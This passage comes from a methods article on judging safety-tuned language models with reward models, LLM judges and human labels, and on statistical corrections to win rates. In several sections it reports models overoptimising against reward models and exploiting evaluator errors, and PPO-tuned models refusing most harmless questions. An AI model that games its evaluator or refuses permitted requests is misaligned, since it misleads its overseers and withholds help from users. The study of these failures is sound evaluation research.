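| Reward Soup | 0.456 (5) | 5.552 (2) | 4.757 (2) | 8.646 (1) |

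The study's main claim holds with either evaluator, since Preference Vector ranked first for helpfulness with both, on this model and on the two others in the study. Lower in the ranking, BFPO and Reward Soup change places, so someone choosing between those two for a helpful small model would choose differently depending on whether they used Beaver's scores or GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's helpfulness scores span only 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, so the order of the middle three could easily change in another run.

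A third evaluator, Google's Perspective API, which rates how toxic a text is, almost reversed the ranking for harmlessness. On Llama-3.1-8B, Beaver and GPT-4o ranked all five methods identically, with Reward Soup and Safe-RLHF as the most harmless. Perspective API rated the responses of those two methods as the most toxic. All its scores were between 0.046 and 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1, so none of the methods produced much toxic language. Perspective API detects abusive wording, which polite instructions for a burglary don't contain, so its ranking should not be treated as a third measure of harmlessness.

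Liang and colleagues also asked computer science and engineering students to rank responses from four of the methods without knowing which method had produced each response. Each method's win rate is measured against the other three.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Preference Vector | 77.5% | 52.2% |
| BFPO | 52.3% | 34.1% |
| Reward Soup | 38.4% | 58.6% |
| Safe-RLHF | 31.8% | 55.0% |

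The students ranked Preference Vector as the most helpful, as both evaluators did, and BFPO second. Beaver also ranked BFPO second on Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, but not on Llama-3.1-8B, and GPT-4o never did. Whether Beaver is closer than GPT-4o to human judgement depends on which language model wrote the responses that the students ranked, and the study doesn't specify which one.

Liang and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o favoured complete answers, while people cared more about whether the opening sentences addressed the question. People also disliked very short answers. For example, GPT-4o accepted the single word "Auckland" as an answer to a question about New Zealand's biggest city, but people found it unsatisfactory.

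### A judge with different priorities

Evaluators can also give different results because researchers have set them to weigh the criteria differently. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RACO, a method that trains a model on helpfulness and harmlessness labels together. When the two sets of labels would change the model's weights in conflicting directions, RACO looks for an update that serves both. Its developers choose in advance how much each criterion counts. The study compares RACO with two simpler methods on four small Qwen and Gemma models.

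The unified Beaver models scored helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and RACO generally had the better trade-off between them. Its advantage stood out most on base Qwen3-4B and instruction-tuned Gemma3-4B, where, according to Chen and colleagues, it was the only method that consistently balanced both criteria.

GPT-5.1 then compared RACO's responses with those of each rival and gave a single verdict. On the same two language models, with a helpfulness weight of 0.2 or 0.5, RACO's win rate was below 50% in six of eight comparisons, probably because the judge was instructed to put harmlessness first. When harmlessness had a high weight in training, RACO lost a little harmlessness for a much larger gain in helpfulness. Beaver's two scores show both the loss and the gain. A single verdict that puts harmlessness first records only a loss, even if GPT-5.1 and Beaver agree completely about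 how helpful and how harmful each response is.

The six results are not evidence that RACO was worse, either. Every published win rate is a multiple of 0.5/83, so the test apparently used 83 prompts and counted ties as half wins. With 83 prompts, the interval around a win rate near 50% is about ±11 points. RACO's lowest win rate, 43%, is within that range of 50%, and its highest, 79%, is far outside it.

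Researchers should compare the instructions and labels behind the evaluators before treating a conflict between them as a sign of error. If one evaluator gives safety more weight than the other does, the disagreement may be about priorities, which more data would not resolve.

### When the evaluator helped to train the model

An independent evaluator matters most when the first one was used to train the language model, because the model may have learned to exploit that evaluator's errors.

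In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of people because they needed far more judgements than people could supply. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised language models against those smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell with enough optimisation, an effect called overoptimisation.

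For best-of-N sampling, in which a reward model picks the best of several responses, they fitted the change in the gold score with a simple formula:

gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far optimisation has moved the responses from the original model's. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gain peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and falls to zero when d is 10. Researchers who tracked only the smaller reward model's score would not see the decline.

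Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that reward models with about equal accuracy on ordinary test data could still disagree widely about the responses of a language model trained against one of them. Those responses no longer resembled the preference data, so the data had not determined how to score them. Combining several reward models reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because all of them shared some errors. Combinations worked better when the reward models came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning.

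The preference vector study contains a more recent example. Liang and colleagues built a second version of their vectors from models trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, against reward models. They scored both versions with Beaver and tested how often the models refused 817 harmless factual questions. GPT-4o rated each answer from 0 (no refusal) to 1 (complete refusal), and the last column shows the average rating.

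| Language model | Training | Helpfulness, Beaver | Harmlessness, Beaver | Refusal of harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | DPO | 1.385 | 3.585 | 0.164 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | PPO | 1.888 | 5.475 | 0.707 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | 2.003 | 3.250 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PPO | 2.474 | 5.926 | 0.698 |
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 1.342 | 2.465 | 0.263 |
| Mistral-7B | PPO | 0.317 | 3.110 | 0.825 |

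On both Llama models, the PPO version scores better than the DPO version on both Beaver measures, so researchers with no other evidence would choose it. The refusal test showed that the PPO version refuses roughly 70% of harmless questions, a serious fault that the Beaver scores missed. Overoptimisation is a likely explanation, because the Beaver evaluators and the reward models used for PPO were trained on the same dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. Another possible explanation is that the Beaver reward model never scored these refusals, since the Beaver scores and the refusal ratings come from different prompts.

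### Overlap in the recent studies

Overlap between training and evaluation distorts a comparison less if both sides share it equally. In the preference vector study, all five methods learned from PKU-SafeRLHF, but Reward Soup and Safe-RLHF also trained against reward models built from it, which makes their training more similar to the Beaver evaluation. On Llama-3.2-3B, Safe-RLHF ranked first for harmlessness with Beaver and third with GPT-4o, as one would expect if it had learned to score well with Beaver in particular. The pattern did not hold on Mistral-7B, where Safe-RLHF ranked third with Beaver and second with GPT-4o.

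In the RACO study, all three methods used preference labels from PKU-SafeRLHF for training, and the Beaver evaluators come from the same project. The comparison among the three methods is fair in this respect, but comparing them with the models before training is not, since some of the improvement in Beaver scores may only reflect labels shared by the tuned models and the evaluator. Chen and colleagues' GPT-5.1 results can't be used to check this, because they compare RACO only with the other two methods.

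TUSA and MARA use the same trained supervisor, so any overlap from its training affects both. But TUSA, unlike MARA, has two settings that control how often the supervisor intervenes. Zhu and colleagues tuned these on validation data, choosing different values for different language models and benchmarks. If they tuned them by Beaver scores, which seems likely because Beaver was their standard evaluator, TUSA had a small advantage under Beaver that it would lose under another evaluator. That might explain part of the ten-point drop in its helpfulness gain when GPT-4 did the scoring.

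This last kind of overlap is easy to overlook because no model is trained on the evaluator's scores. Researchers can avoid it by choosing settings with one evaluator and reporting results from another.

### An LLM judge with instructions about safety

Researchers can instruct an LLM judge how to treat refusals. Zhu and colleagues told GPT-4 to treat usefulness and safety as unrelated and to ignore safety when comparing helpfulness. Liang and colleagues told GPT-4o in their prompt that a response can be helpful even if its content is harmful, and that a harmless response may not be helpful. A judge that follows such instructions behaves much like a helpfulness-only reward model, so its judgments on harmful prompts have the same limits as the second row of the invented example.

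*Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) avoids this difficulty by using only harmless requests that look harmful, taken from *XSTest* and two versions of OR-Bench, so a refusal has no safety benefit to set against its unhelpfulness. It compares four released models, including Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B, with copies whose weights have been edited to suppress refusals. GPT-5-mini judges each pair of responses only on usefulness, in English and five other languages. The share of comparisons won by the edited copy is called the "safety cost".

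In most cases, safety tuning reduced response quality more in other languages than in English. On the hardest prompts, differences in refusal rates explained most of this pattern. On XSTest and the standard OR-Bench, those differences were close to zero in most settings, but a difference in quality remained that counting refusals alone would have missed. When both versions answered, one was usually preferred because it gave more usable or more complete information.

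The name "safety cost" can mislead because two equally good models would each win half the comparisons, giving a cost of 50%. In a check on three of the models, the original, safety-trained versions won about 68% of the English comparisons with the edited copies, a cost of about 32%. On average, GPT-5-mini rated the safety-trained answers as more useful. Editing the weights may have damaged the copies in other ways, or GPT-5-mini may still have favoured cautious answers despite its instructions.

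Such a judge costs more than an open reward model. Yoon and colleagues used only 100 prompts from each benchmark to save money. Even so, the main comparison needed 14,400 verdicts from a commercial service, because it covered six languages and four models and presented every pair in both orders to offset position bias.

The judge's instructions also need testing. Three native speakers, one each for English, Korean and Chinese, judged about 100 pairs apiece. Their agreement with GPT-5-mini was between 0.63 and 0.66 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. When neither the person nor the judge declared a tie, they picked the same winner 88 to 93% of the time, so most of their disagreements were over whether a difference was large enough to matter.

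A quicker test is to give the judge the same pairs with and without the safety instruction. If the tuned model refuses many harmful requests and its win rate on them hardly changes, the instruction probably has little effect on the judge. The harmless *XSTest* pairs in *RewardBench* can then show whether the judge still scores needless refusals above helpful answers.

### When agreement is weak evidence

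Yoon and colleagues also repeated 1,800 of their comparisons with GPT-5.2. The win rates for each language differed by no more than 0.025, and the languages stayed in the same order, which shows that the findings don't depend on the quirks of one small model, GPT-5-mini. But both models come from the same developer and may share training data and tendencies, so this agreement is weaker support than agreement with an unrelated judge would be.

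Agreement between evaluators is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose three evaluators each pick the better response 75% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right on about 42% of prompts and all three are wrong on about 1.6%, so a unanimous verdict is correct 96% of the time. If they make exactly the same errors, every verdict is unanimous but only 75% are correct, so the second and third evaluators add confidence without improving accuracy.

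Real evaluators fall between these extremes, and their documentation gives some idea of where. Two reward models may have been trained on the same preference pairs or started from the same language model. A reward model may also have been trained on an LLM judge's labels. For example, GPT-4o labelled the Tulu preference data, so when a reward model trained on that data agrees with GPT-4o, the agreement partly reflects how well it learned to copy GPT-4o.

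Researchers who have some human labels can measure how often two evaluators make the same errors. Suppose each evaluator disagrees with the human labels on 50 of 200 pairs. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 12 or 13 pairs. If both are wrong on 40, the second evaluator can reveal only 10 of the first one's 50 errors. Some overlap is normal even between unrelated evaluators, because some pairs are hard for any evaluator and some human labels are mistaken.

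Disagreement between closely related evaluators is worth investigating. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and QRM-Gemma-2-27B start from the same language model, but of the two, only QRM consistently ranked full compliance first on Zheng and colleagues' harmful-looking requests. A researcher who used only one of them would not have seen that the result depended on the choice of evaluator.

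## Correcting the win rate with human labels and reporting it

An agreement rate measures how often an evaluator agrees with people, but not which model benefits from the disagreements. If an evaluator with 80% agreement is equally likely to err whichever model's response is better, it measures a true win rate of 60% as 56%, and the better model still comes out ahead.

Now suppose people prefer each model on 50 of 100 prompts, and all 20 of the evaluator's errors favour the tuned model. The tuned model then wins the 50 prompts where people prefer it and 20 where they don't. Two equally good models appear to be 40 points apart, at 70% and 30%, even though the evaluator still agrees with people on 80% of prompts.

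### Random and one-sided errors

Both results follow from one formula, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to LLM judges:

measured win rate = s × w + (1 − t) × (1 − w)

Here w is the win rate that people would give. The sensitivity s is the evaluator's accuracy on prompts where people prefer the tuned model, and the specificity t is its accuracy on the rest. In the first example both are 0.8. In the second, s is 1 and t is 0.6.

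Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a win rate from an evaluator with an agreement rate of r can be off by up to 1 − r in either direction. If an evaluator with 80% agreement gives a win rate of 70%, the true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. Such errors also occur in practice. When Dorner and colleagues scored models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, against Llama 3 70B's answers instead of the correct ones, the ranking of the ten best models changed considerably, although 79% of Llama's answers were correct.

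Adding prompts narrows the interval around a biased win rate without correcting the bias. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on tests of 1,000 responses. For most values of the true score, the ordinary 95% interval almost never contained it.

von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues (2024), in *Favi-Score*, propose a simple measure of one-sidedness:

Favi-Score = (evaluator's margin − human margin) / number of disagreements

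Each margin is the tuned model's wins minus its losses. The score runs from −2, when every disagreement turns a win for the tuned model into a loss, to +2, when every disagreement turns a loss into a win. A score of zero means the errors cancel out. The 70% example scores +2. The 56% example scores −0.4 because random errors pull a win rate towards 50%.

One-sided errors can exaggerate a system's lead even when the evaluator picks the right winner. In von Däniken and colleagues' data on machine translation, people preferred one system on 24.1% of items and the other on 18.6%, a margin of 5.5 points. The automatic metric COMET-22 gave 57.5% and 42.2%, a margin of 15.3 points. A significance test on the metric's results would make the better system's lead look far more certain than the same test on people's preferences.

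### The simple correction

To correct a win rate, researchers need some pairs that both people and the reward model have judged. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a general method for combining a few trusted measurements with many cheap predictions. They tested it on data from fields such as astronomy and ecology, and other researchers have since applied it to language models. For a win rate, it has four steps:

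1. Draw a random sample of the response pairs and have people judge them.
2. Score all the pairs with the reward model.
3. On the labelled sample, subtract the human win rate from the reward model's. The difference estimates the reward model's bias.
4. Subtract that bias from the reward model's win rate on the unlabelled pairs.

In an invented study, the reward model gives the tuned model a win rate of 58% on 2,000 unlabelled pairs of responses to ordinary prompts. People have judged 200 further pairs from the same pool:

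| | Reward model picks tuned | Reward model picks reference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer tuned | 78 | 20 | 98 |
| People prefer reference | 36 | 66 | 102 |
| Total | 114 | 86 | 200 |

On the labelled pairs, the tuned model's win rate is 49% by human labels and 57% by the reward model. The two judgements differ on 56 pairs (28%), and in 36 of these the reward model scores the tuned model's response higher. The Favi-Score is 0.57. The reward model's estimated bias is 8 percentage points, and subtracting this from 58% gives a corrected win rate of 50%.

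Its standard error has to include the uncertainty from both samples:

standard error = √(D/n + R/N)

R is the variance of the reward model's outcomes (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) on the N = 2,000 unlabelled pairs, which is 0.58 × 0.42 = 0.244. D is the variance of the difference between the reward model's outcome and the human label on the n = 200 labelled pairs. That difference is +1 or −1 on 28% of the labelled pairs and averages 0.08, so D is 0.28 − 0.08² = 0.274. These values give a standard error of 3.9 percentage points.

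The 200 human labels alone give a win rate of 49% with a standard error of 3.5 points, so adding 2,000 reward model verdicts made the estimate less precise. This is because the differences between the human and reward model verdicts have a variance of 0.274, higher than the 0.250 for the human verdicts themselves. Near a 50% win rate, the simple correction can improve on human labels alone only if the evaluator agrees with people on more than about 75% of pairs.

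### The tuned correction

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the reward model's verdicts a weight, λ, that depends on how useful they are:

corrected win rate = human rate + λ × (reward model's rate on unlabelled pairs − its rate on labelled pairs)

A weight of 0 uses only the human labels, and a weight of 1 gives the simple correction. The weight that minimises the standard error is:

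λ = C / ((1 + n/N) × R)

C is the covariance between the human and reward model verdicts, which measures how far they rise and fall together. It is the share of pairs on which both pick the tuned model, minus the product of their two win rates: 0.39 − 0.49 × 0.57 = 0.111. The weight is then 0.111/(1.1 × 0.244), or about 0.41, and the corrected win rate is 49 + 0.41 × (58 − 57) = 49.4%. If H is the variance of the human verdicts, the standard error is:

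√((H + λ²R − 2λC)/n + λ²R/N)

This comes to 3.2 points. The table compares the methods, including the Rogan-Gladen estimator, an older correction that Lee and colleagues recommend. The estimator comes from research on imperfect medical tests. It estimates s and t from the labelled pairs, then solves for w in the formula for the measured win rate.

| Method | Win rate | Standard error | 95% interval |
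|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 58.0% | 1.1 points | 56% to 60% |
| Human labels alone | 49.0% | 3.5 points | 42% to 56% |
| Simple correction | 50.0% | 3.9 points | 42% to 58% |
| Tuned correction | 49.4% | 3.2 points | 43% to 56% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 51.3% | 7.5 points | 37% to 66% |

The reward model alone gives by far the narrowest interval, but also the most misleading one, because it suggests that safety tuning clearly improved the answers. The other four methods give no evidence of an improvement. They also don't rule out a drop of 5 points, which all their intervals include.

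Rogan-Gladen does badly here because it divides by s + t − 1, which is only 0.44 for this reward model, so any error in the estimates more than doubles. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that with large samples even the simple correction has a smaller standard error than Rogan-Gladen. They also prove that for win-or-loss labels the tuned correction is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions.

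These corrections don't require researchers to know why the reward model errs, so they avoid the main risk of adjusting for length, which is removing real differences in quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) gives an example. In a set of machine-written summaries, longer ones tended to have higher human ratings, and adjusting a judge's verdicts for length lowered its success at finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43.

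### How many human labels a reward model saves

In the invented study, the tuned correction is as precise as about 244 human labels would be on their own. The 2,000 reward model verdicts are therefore worth about 44 labels. Scoring more pairs would hardly help, because Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method using randomly chosen labels can multiply their value by more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

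where ρ is the correlation between the human and reward model verdicts. Here ρ is 0.45 and the limit is 1.25, so even a million scored pairs would make 200 labels worth only 250.

The next table gives the limit for other agreement rates, assuming a true win rate of 50% and errors that favour neither model.

| Agreement with people | Most that 200 human labels can be worth |
|---|---|
| 70% | 238 |
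| 80% | 313 |
| 85% | 392 |
| 90% | 556 |

Real evaluators tend to be near the top of this table. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences on 68.34% of comparisons between chatbots. In *AutoEval Done Right* (2024), Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the tuned correction to 16,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. This was equivalent to having 20 to 25% more human labels, and no judge they tried gave a gain above 35%. Dorner and colleagues report that gains in earlier studies rarely exceeded 50%.

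Dorner and colleagues show that a judge can at most double the value of human labels if it is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. This limit doesn't strictly apply to a close comparison of two models, because it assumes that the judge's agreement rate with human labels is no higher than the score being estimated, and that score is a win rate near 50%. An evaluator that agrees with human labels 90% of the time could more than double their value, but such an evaluator is unlikely on ordinary prompts because people often disagree about which response is better.

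An evaluator can also have a high agreement rate and still be useless. Suppose people prefer the tuned model's response on 90% of harmful prompts, and an evaluator picks it on a random 90% without reading the responses. The two agree on 82% of prompts and give the same win rate, but the evaluator's verdicts contain no information about any particular pair, so they don't reduce the number of human labels needed.

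Researchers may get a little more from a reward model by using the size of the score difference. They can use the Bradley-Terry formula to convert each difference into the probability that one response is preferred, and use that probability in place of the 1 or 0. In Dorner and colleagues' tests on MMLU, probabilities saved more labels than yes-or-no verdicts did. The correction remains valid even if the probabilities are inaccurate.

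Studies using this reward model should still plan for almost as many human labels as they would need without it. A study that needs 620 human labels to rule out a 5-point decline without the reward model would need about 510 with it, plus about 5,100 scored pairs.

### Choosing which pairs people label

The correction works only if the labelled pairs are a random sample of the pairs it is applied to. Suppose researchers leave every pair that contains a refusal unlabelled because those pairs seem easy to judge. If the reward model scores refusals too highly, the labelled pairs will show no bias, and the correction will leave the win rate inflated. Boyeau and colleagues warn that the intervals may no longer be valid without random sampling.

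The sample should be random within each prompt set, and each set's win rate should be corrected separately, because a reward model may favour the tuned model on harmful prompts and the reference model on ordinary ones. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) shows that sampling and correcting within groups can also give much narrower intervals for the overall result. But if 200 labels are spread evenly over four prompt sets, each set has only 50, and an estimate from those labels alone has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so it may be better to label only two of the sets, with more labels in each.

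Borderline prompts often warrant more labels than a random sample would give them. Suppose 10% of a pool of everyday requests are borderline. A random sample of 200 would include only about 20 of them, so researchers might instead label 100 borderline pairs and 100 others. If people prefer the tuned model on 30% of the borderline pairs and 50% of the others, the plain average is 40%, which is too low for the whole pool. Weighting each group by its share of the pool gives 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 50% = 48%.

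The extra borderline labels narrow the 95% interval for borderline prompts from about ±20 points to ±9, but they widen the interval for the whole pool from about ±7 to ±9. This tradeoff is usually worthwhile in a study of over-refusal.

*Active Statistical Inference* (2024) extends this idea by choosing pairs for labelling more often when the evaluator is unsure about them. Each label is weighted by the inverse of its pair's chance of being chosen, which keeps the estimate unbiased. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that the method can produce very wide intervals if the evaluator's uncertainty is a poor guide to its errors. This is a real risk with reward models, because small score gaps do not reliably identify the pairs people disagree about, so grouping pairs by prompt type is safer.

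Researchers should also set the sampling plan before they see any labels. If they keep adding labels until the result looks good, the standard confidence intervals no longer apply. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most of these methods assume a plan that doesn't depend on earlier preferences, and offers an alternative for ranking several models.

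Error rates estimated from human labels for one tuned model may not apply to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examined how well LLM judges marked two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, s + t − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement, was 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's. Correcting both models' scores with error rates from only one of them could reverse the comparison and produce an interval that excluded the true value. A study of six tuned models therefore needs human labels for each of the six comparisons with the reference model.

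### What to ask the raters

Raters should be outsiders who don't know the study's hypothesis, which model wrote each response, or how the reward model scored it. The order of the two responses should vary at random.

The human labellers should answer separate questions about helpfulness and harmlessness, as Dai and colleagues' labellers did. If they gave a single overall preference, the corrected win rate would mix the two in unknown proportions.

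Each question gets its own correction, with its own weight for the reward model. On harmful prompts, a reward model that favours refusals may tend to give the higher score to the response that raters call less helpful. The weight for helpfulness is then negative, and the correction still works. Raters should be allowed to declare ties, which can count as 0.5. With ties, the variances must come from the actual labels, because the shortcuts in the worked example assume only wins and losses.

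The corrected figure estimates what these raters would have said about all the pairs, including any mistakes they would have made.

### What a report should state

A study can report most of the following in a paragraph and a small table. Readers need this information to tell a real change in quality from a flaw in the comparison.

| What to state | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The reward model's name and exact version | Readers assume a different version, which may score harmless responses quite differently |
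| What its training labels measured | A helpfulness model has marked down correct refusals |
| Any data or reward model shared with the tuned model's training or choice of settings | The tuned model has learned the evaluator's preferences or its errors |
| Wins, losses and ties for harmful, ordinary and borderline prompts separately | Wins from refusing harmful requests hide worse answers elsewhere |
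| Each model's average response length in each prompt set | The win rate partly reflects length bias |
| Each model's refusal rate in each prompt set | The tuned model over-refuses, or wins on harmful prompts merely by refusing everything |
| The number of prompts and a 95% interval for each result | "No difference" means only that the study was too small to find one |
| Results from a second evaluator with different training data | The conclusion depends on one evaluator's quirks |
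| How researchers chose the human-labelled pairs, the counts of agreement and disagreement, and the corrected win rate | The evaluator's errors favour one model |
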